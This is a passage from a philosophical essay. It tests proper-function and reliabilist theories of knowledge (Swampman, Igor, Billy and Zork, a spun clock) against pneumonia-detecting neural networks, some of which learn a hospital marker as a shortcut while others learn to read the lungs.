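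Sosa thought he could explain the lesion without appealing to design or proper function by saying that a lesion is not a faculty. Plantinga (1993), in *Why We Need Proper Function*, replied that a faculty is the sort of thing that can work well or badly, so Sosa had brought in the idea he meant to avoid. Plantinga may be right about the word "faculty", but there is a simpler difference between Sam's lesion and a sound network. The lesion leads to the same belief about itself whatever else is going on, and Sam could not use it to find out whether anyone else has a lesion. A sound network gives different answers for sick and healthy lungs, even for patients it has never processed before. Sosa's idea of a competence, a disposition that makes success likely across a range of cases, already separates the two without mentioning design.

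### Swampman and Igor

Sosa's own objection to proper functionalism used Swampman, a character borrowed from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing beside it. By chance, it also rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact copy of him. The copy goes home and carries on with the article Davidson was writing. Nobody designed Swampman and he has no ancestors, so he seems to have no design plan. Yet Sosa thought Swampman could have knowledge soon after the lightning struck, if not immediately.

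Boyce and Moon's *In Defense of Proper Functionalism* quotes Feldman's case of Igor. Drs. Frank and Stein build Igor to form beliefs, but they forget the part that would make him look at several examples before he generalizes. He jumps to conclusions until a brain lesion causes him to check more examples first, so he now reasons well because of the damage. Feldman sees no reason to doubt Igor's conclusions just because he isn't working as his makers designed him to.

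Plantinga doubts that a being with beliefs, such as Swampman, could come into existence by chance, and points out that failing to see why something is impossible is different from seeing that it is possible. He also argues that if such a being could appear by chance, it could equally well appear with a design plan. He reasons that Swampman could get drunk or have a heart attack, and that a heart that can fail must have a way it is supposed to work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Graham also doubts that Swampman is possible. He has suggested that if Swampman is possible, he may come to function properly without natural selection or a designer.

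The doubt about possibility does not apply to networks. A program could fill a computer's memory with random numbers that exactly matched the weights of a sound, trained network. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, this would be as unlikely as 32 million coin tosses all landing the right way, so it will never happen, but we understand how it could. The accidental copy would read every X-ray just as the trained network does. Plantinga's second reply would count the copy as functioning properly. But if a design plan can arise by chance, proper function no longer depends on where an ability came from, and Boyce and Moon warn that proper functionalism would then hardly differ from the view that reliability is enough.

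Feldman also brought up a pair of twins, described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who could see at a glance that 111 matches had fallen on the floor. Plantinga answered that their minds need not be malfunctioning, because they, like Mozart, may have a slightly different design plan from other people. Igor is a harder case for Plantinga, who can't give the same answer because we know that Igor's makers designed him to jump to conclusions.

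The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Holly Smith. If a computer scientist built computers with the same mental abilities as people, and nobody had designed people, then on Plantinga's theory the computers would know things and we would not, which is very hard to believe. Philosophers who derive design plans from evolution can answer that evolution would give people a plan too, but it is still odd that the computers' knowledge should depend on someone having meant them to get things right.

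Boyce and Moon try to explain why the Swampman and Igor cases are so persuasive by tracing both to one principle. It holds that if one person knows something, then anyone who forms the same belief in the same way in similar surroundings knows it too. They argue against it with two children. Billy, a human baby, has a birth defect that makes him believe a red ball has ceased to exist when it goes behind a screen. He is in a laboratory where a hidden laser happens to destroy every red ball that goes behind the screen. His belief is true, but Boyce and Moon think it clear that he doesn't know. Zork is an alien child on a planet where red spheres pop into existence and vanish as soon as an observer looks away. Children of his species naturally believe that an unseen red sphere is gone, just as ours believe that an unseen ball is still there, and Zork knows that it is gone. If aliens take Billy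 to Zork's planet, the two children will form the same belief about the same sphere by the same physical process. They will differ only in how each came to have his tendency, so if Zork knows and Billy does not, the principle is false.

The argument depends on Boyce and Moon's claim that if Billy lacks knowledge in the laboratory, he also lacks it on the planet. A critic could accept the first verdict and reject the second. In the laboratory, a machine Billy knows nothing about makes the facts match his belief, whereas on the planet red spheres really do behave as he expects. He was lucky that the aliens took him there, but a person with an odd tendency may move to a place where it serves her well.

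Jeff Tolly's objection, as Boyce and Moon report it, is that whether Billy knows may depend on what will happen to him later. If the scientists will release him in a week, he will make mistakes about every hidden red ball he meets, and he clearly doesn't know. If they will keep him and their laser for life, Tolly finds it much less obvious that he doesn't know. He concludes that reliability explains the verdicts. A way of forming beliefs has to give true beliefs in most sufficiently similar situations, and Billy's does so only if he never leaves the laboratory.

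A shortcut network that will soon be moved to a hospital with different markers closely resembles the Billy who leaves in a week, and one that stays at the first hospital for good resembles the Billy who never leaves.

Boyce and Moon answer with the case of Sally, an ordinary baby at home who correctly believes that a red ball is still there after it rolls behind the couch. In a week the scientists will kidnap her and start destroying every red ball she loses sight of. Her tendency will then be as unreliable as Billy's, but she knows now that this ball is there. The same seems true of a sound network whose next hospital has many patients with another illness that looks like pneumonia. It will make many mistakes there, but they don't make its answer about the woman with the broken hip any worse. So Tolly's explanation cannot be complete. But Sally's case doesn't show that origins matter, because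 a theory based on what a belief responds to could also distinguish her from Billy in his laboratory.

### A blow to the head and a spun clock

In another of Tolly's cases, the accident leaves a general ability and not just one odd belief. Liz, an ordinary person, takes some hard blows to the eye sockets that change her eyes and brain so that she can see twice as many shades of color as anyone else. She seems to know which shades she sees, although her eyes are not working as they should.

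Boyce and Moon reply that it depends on what the blows did. If they only made her eyes more sensitive, and her brain adapted to the richer signal as a healthy brain adapts to change, then she does know, because the part of her that interprets the signal is working properly. But if the blows rewired her brain at random, so that chance alone determined whether she would see colors accurately or be systematically misled, they argue that she doesn't know, even if she ended up seeing accurately and will keep doing so.

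Their argument for this second verdict is a variation on Russell's stopped clock. Gloria's older sister takes a reliable clock off the wall, spins its hands wildly and hangs it up again without looking. By luck, the hands have landed on the right time. Gloria looks at the clock a moment later and believes, correctly, that it is almost noon. She doesn't seem to know this. If she had come in three hours later, the clock would have correctly shown almost three, but it would be strange if waiting had given her knowledge.

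This casts doubt on the idea of holding the network's weights fixed. By three o'clock the clock is running well, and a small change just before Gloria looks would not have made it wrong. Boyce and Moon say that her belief then has time-slice safety, meaning that it is true in the close worlds that share the actual past up to about the moment she forms it. But it lacks historical safety, because her sister could easily have spun the hands a little harder. A sound network's answers have time-slice safety, but many of them lack historical safety because seventy seeds in a hundred are bad. If Gloria needs historical safety, the network may need it too.

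Gloria, however, is separate from the clock she relies on and cannot tell it from a wrong one, much like the doctor who reads the network's answer on a screen. Boyce and Moon extend the verdict to Liz, whose eyes and brain are part of her. This step is doubtful, because we can agree that Gloria doesn't know the time without having any view about whether the spin made the clock worse at keeping it. The spun clock is therefore a strong reason to deny that the doctor with an untested network has knowledge, but a much weaker reason to deny that the network does.

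Boyce and Moon also draw a general condition from the clock that is more useful than the comparison. For someone to have knowledge, the right sort of explanation must link how they formed the belief to the fact that forming it that way led to the truth. If nothing links the two, the belief is true by coincidence. They add that the explanation must come from faculties whose purpose is truth, working properly according to a good plan.

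### What training selects

There is an explanation of this kind for a sound network. Batch after batch, training strengthened its response to cloudy patches because responding to them led to correct answers. The patches went with the label "pneumonia" because the illness causes them and had also led doctors to make the diagnosis.

Boyce and Moon report that Graham has suggested something similar could help Liz. If feedback explains why the changes to her vision persist, her visual system may have acquired a new function aimed at truth. Training a network consists of such feedback. Philosophers who explain design plans by evolution can hardly object to the network's random initial weights, since natural selection also works on chance variations.

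However, this account also fits the shortcut networks. Training strengthened their response to the marker because that response also led to correct answers, and the training objective measures only error. If selection is enough to give a network a function, then all hundred networks work properly at the first hospital, the environment that training fitted them for. Their answers there are very likely to be true. The shortcut networks would then meet all four of Plantinga's conditions.

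One of Boyce and Moon's cases shows why they would not want this result. Micha sees what looks like a vase on a pedestal. It is a hologram, but the pedestal projects an image of whatever is hidden inside it, and that is a real vase. His belief that there is a vase in front of him depends on the real vase and is not true by coincidence, yet he doesn't know there is one. Boyce and Moon explain that his belief is true because of how someone built the pedestal, not because human eyes are well designed. One could say the same of a shortcut network, which is right because of how the hospital sorts its patients. But human eyes did not evolve among such pedestals, whereas the network developed among those markers, and selection in that setting gave it whatever function it has.

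Proper functionalists could appeal to the engineers' intentions instead. The engineers wanted a network that detects pneumonia, and they assumed it would do so by responding to the lungs. By that standard the shortcut networks are defective even when they are right, which seems correct. But the sound networks also fare worse, because Boyce and Moon require success to be attributable to a good plan. The engineers' plan was to train on these X-rays and trust the score. That plan produces a lung-reading network three times in ten, so when it succeeds, the success is due in large part to the seed.

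So selection explains too much, since it accounts for reliance on the marker as well as on the lungs, and intention explains too little. Neither explains why this particular network settled on the lungs, which was an accident. Once it had, it needed no further luck to succeed at other hospitals, because pneumonia clouds the lungs there too.

This makes a sound network more like Igor than like Sam. Sam's lesion gives him one belief, which no feedback ever shaped, and no way of finding anything out. Igor's accident gives him a good way of reaching conclusions on many subjects, one that his makers' plan would not have given him. The hospital's engineers likewise left out something that would have steered every network away from the marker, and a good seed made up for the omission.

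The comparison with Igor fails in one respect. His lesion improved the way he learns, since he now checks more examples before he generalizes. The seed did not improve the way the sound network learns. The network learned from the same X-rays in the same way as its siblings and happened to settle on the better feature, much as the old Igor might jump to a conclusion that turns out to be right. If the network believed that the lungs are what matters, that belief would be true by luck and would not be knowledge.

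Miščević took from Dummett a worry about convictions that fit the facts by blind luck, and it seems correct about those convictions. But a diagnosis doesn't have to rest on any such belief. Infants can see that a toy is in front of them without ever having wondered whether their eyes are reliable. If they can know that the toy is there, a sound network's answer about one patient's lungs can be epistemically acceptable even though the network learned by luck to rely on lungs.

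### Keeping the seed that passes

Engineers don't have to accept whatever the first seed gives them. Suppose they train many networks and test each on X-rays from a hospital where the marker agrees with the diagnosis only half the time. They keep a network if it gets at least eight images out of ten right. A sound network, which is right 95% of the time, passes with a probability of about 99%. A shortcut network has a 50% chance on each image, and the probability that it gets eight or more right is

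(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 5.5%.

Out of a hundred networks, about 30 sound ones and 4 shortcut ones would pass, so passing the test raises a network's chance of being sound from 30% to 89%. With twenty images and a pass mark of sixteen, the chance rises to about 99%. The engineers wouldn't need to train many networks either, because if each new seed has a 30% chance of being good, the chance that ten in a row are bad is 2.8%.

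Training followed by the test is now a reliable way to acquire a method by any standard Goldman might have chosen. The engineers' intentions also start to matter, because they keep the network because it can read lungs and would have thrown it away if it couldn't. Similarly, if Gloria's sister had checked the clock against her phone before hanging it up, and would have reset the hands if they were wrong, Gloria would know the time when she looked, even though the hands would be exactly where the lucky spin left them.

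The test settles most of the worry about origins for the engineers and the doctor, but it is less clear that it changes anything for the network. An orchestra's auditions explain why everyone in it can read music, but not why a particular violinist can, since she learned as a child. Similarly, the test explains why the hospital is using a network that reads lungs, but the starting weights and the training explain why that network reads them. If an accidental origin keeps an untested network from having knowledge, then either the selected network still lacks knowledge or it gained knowledge by passing the test, without any change in its weights. Millikan and Graham might accept the second answer, since natural selection also keeps some variants and discards others. But natural selection builds on what it keeps over many generations, while a single test only sorts finished networks, unless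 the engineers go on to train the networks that pass.

The test images also have to differ from the training images in the right way. Choosing the seed with the best score on familiar data would not help, and in the speech recognition experiment that seed had the highest error rate on the unfamiliar recordings. Even a test on unfamiliar images detects a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on those images. Suppose both hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, and those machines produce slightly blurred images. A network that relied on the blur might pass the test, and the engineers would then keep it, deliberately and with good evidence, for an ability it doesn't have.
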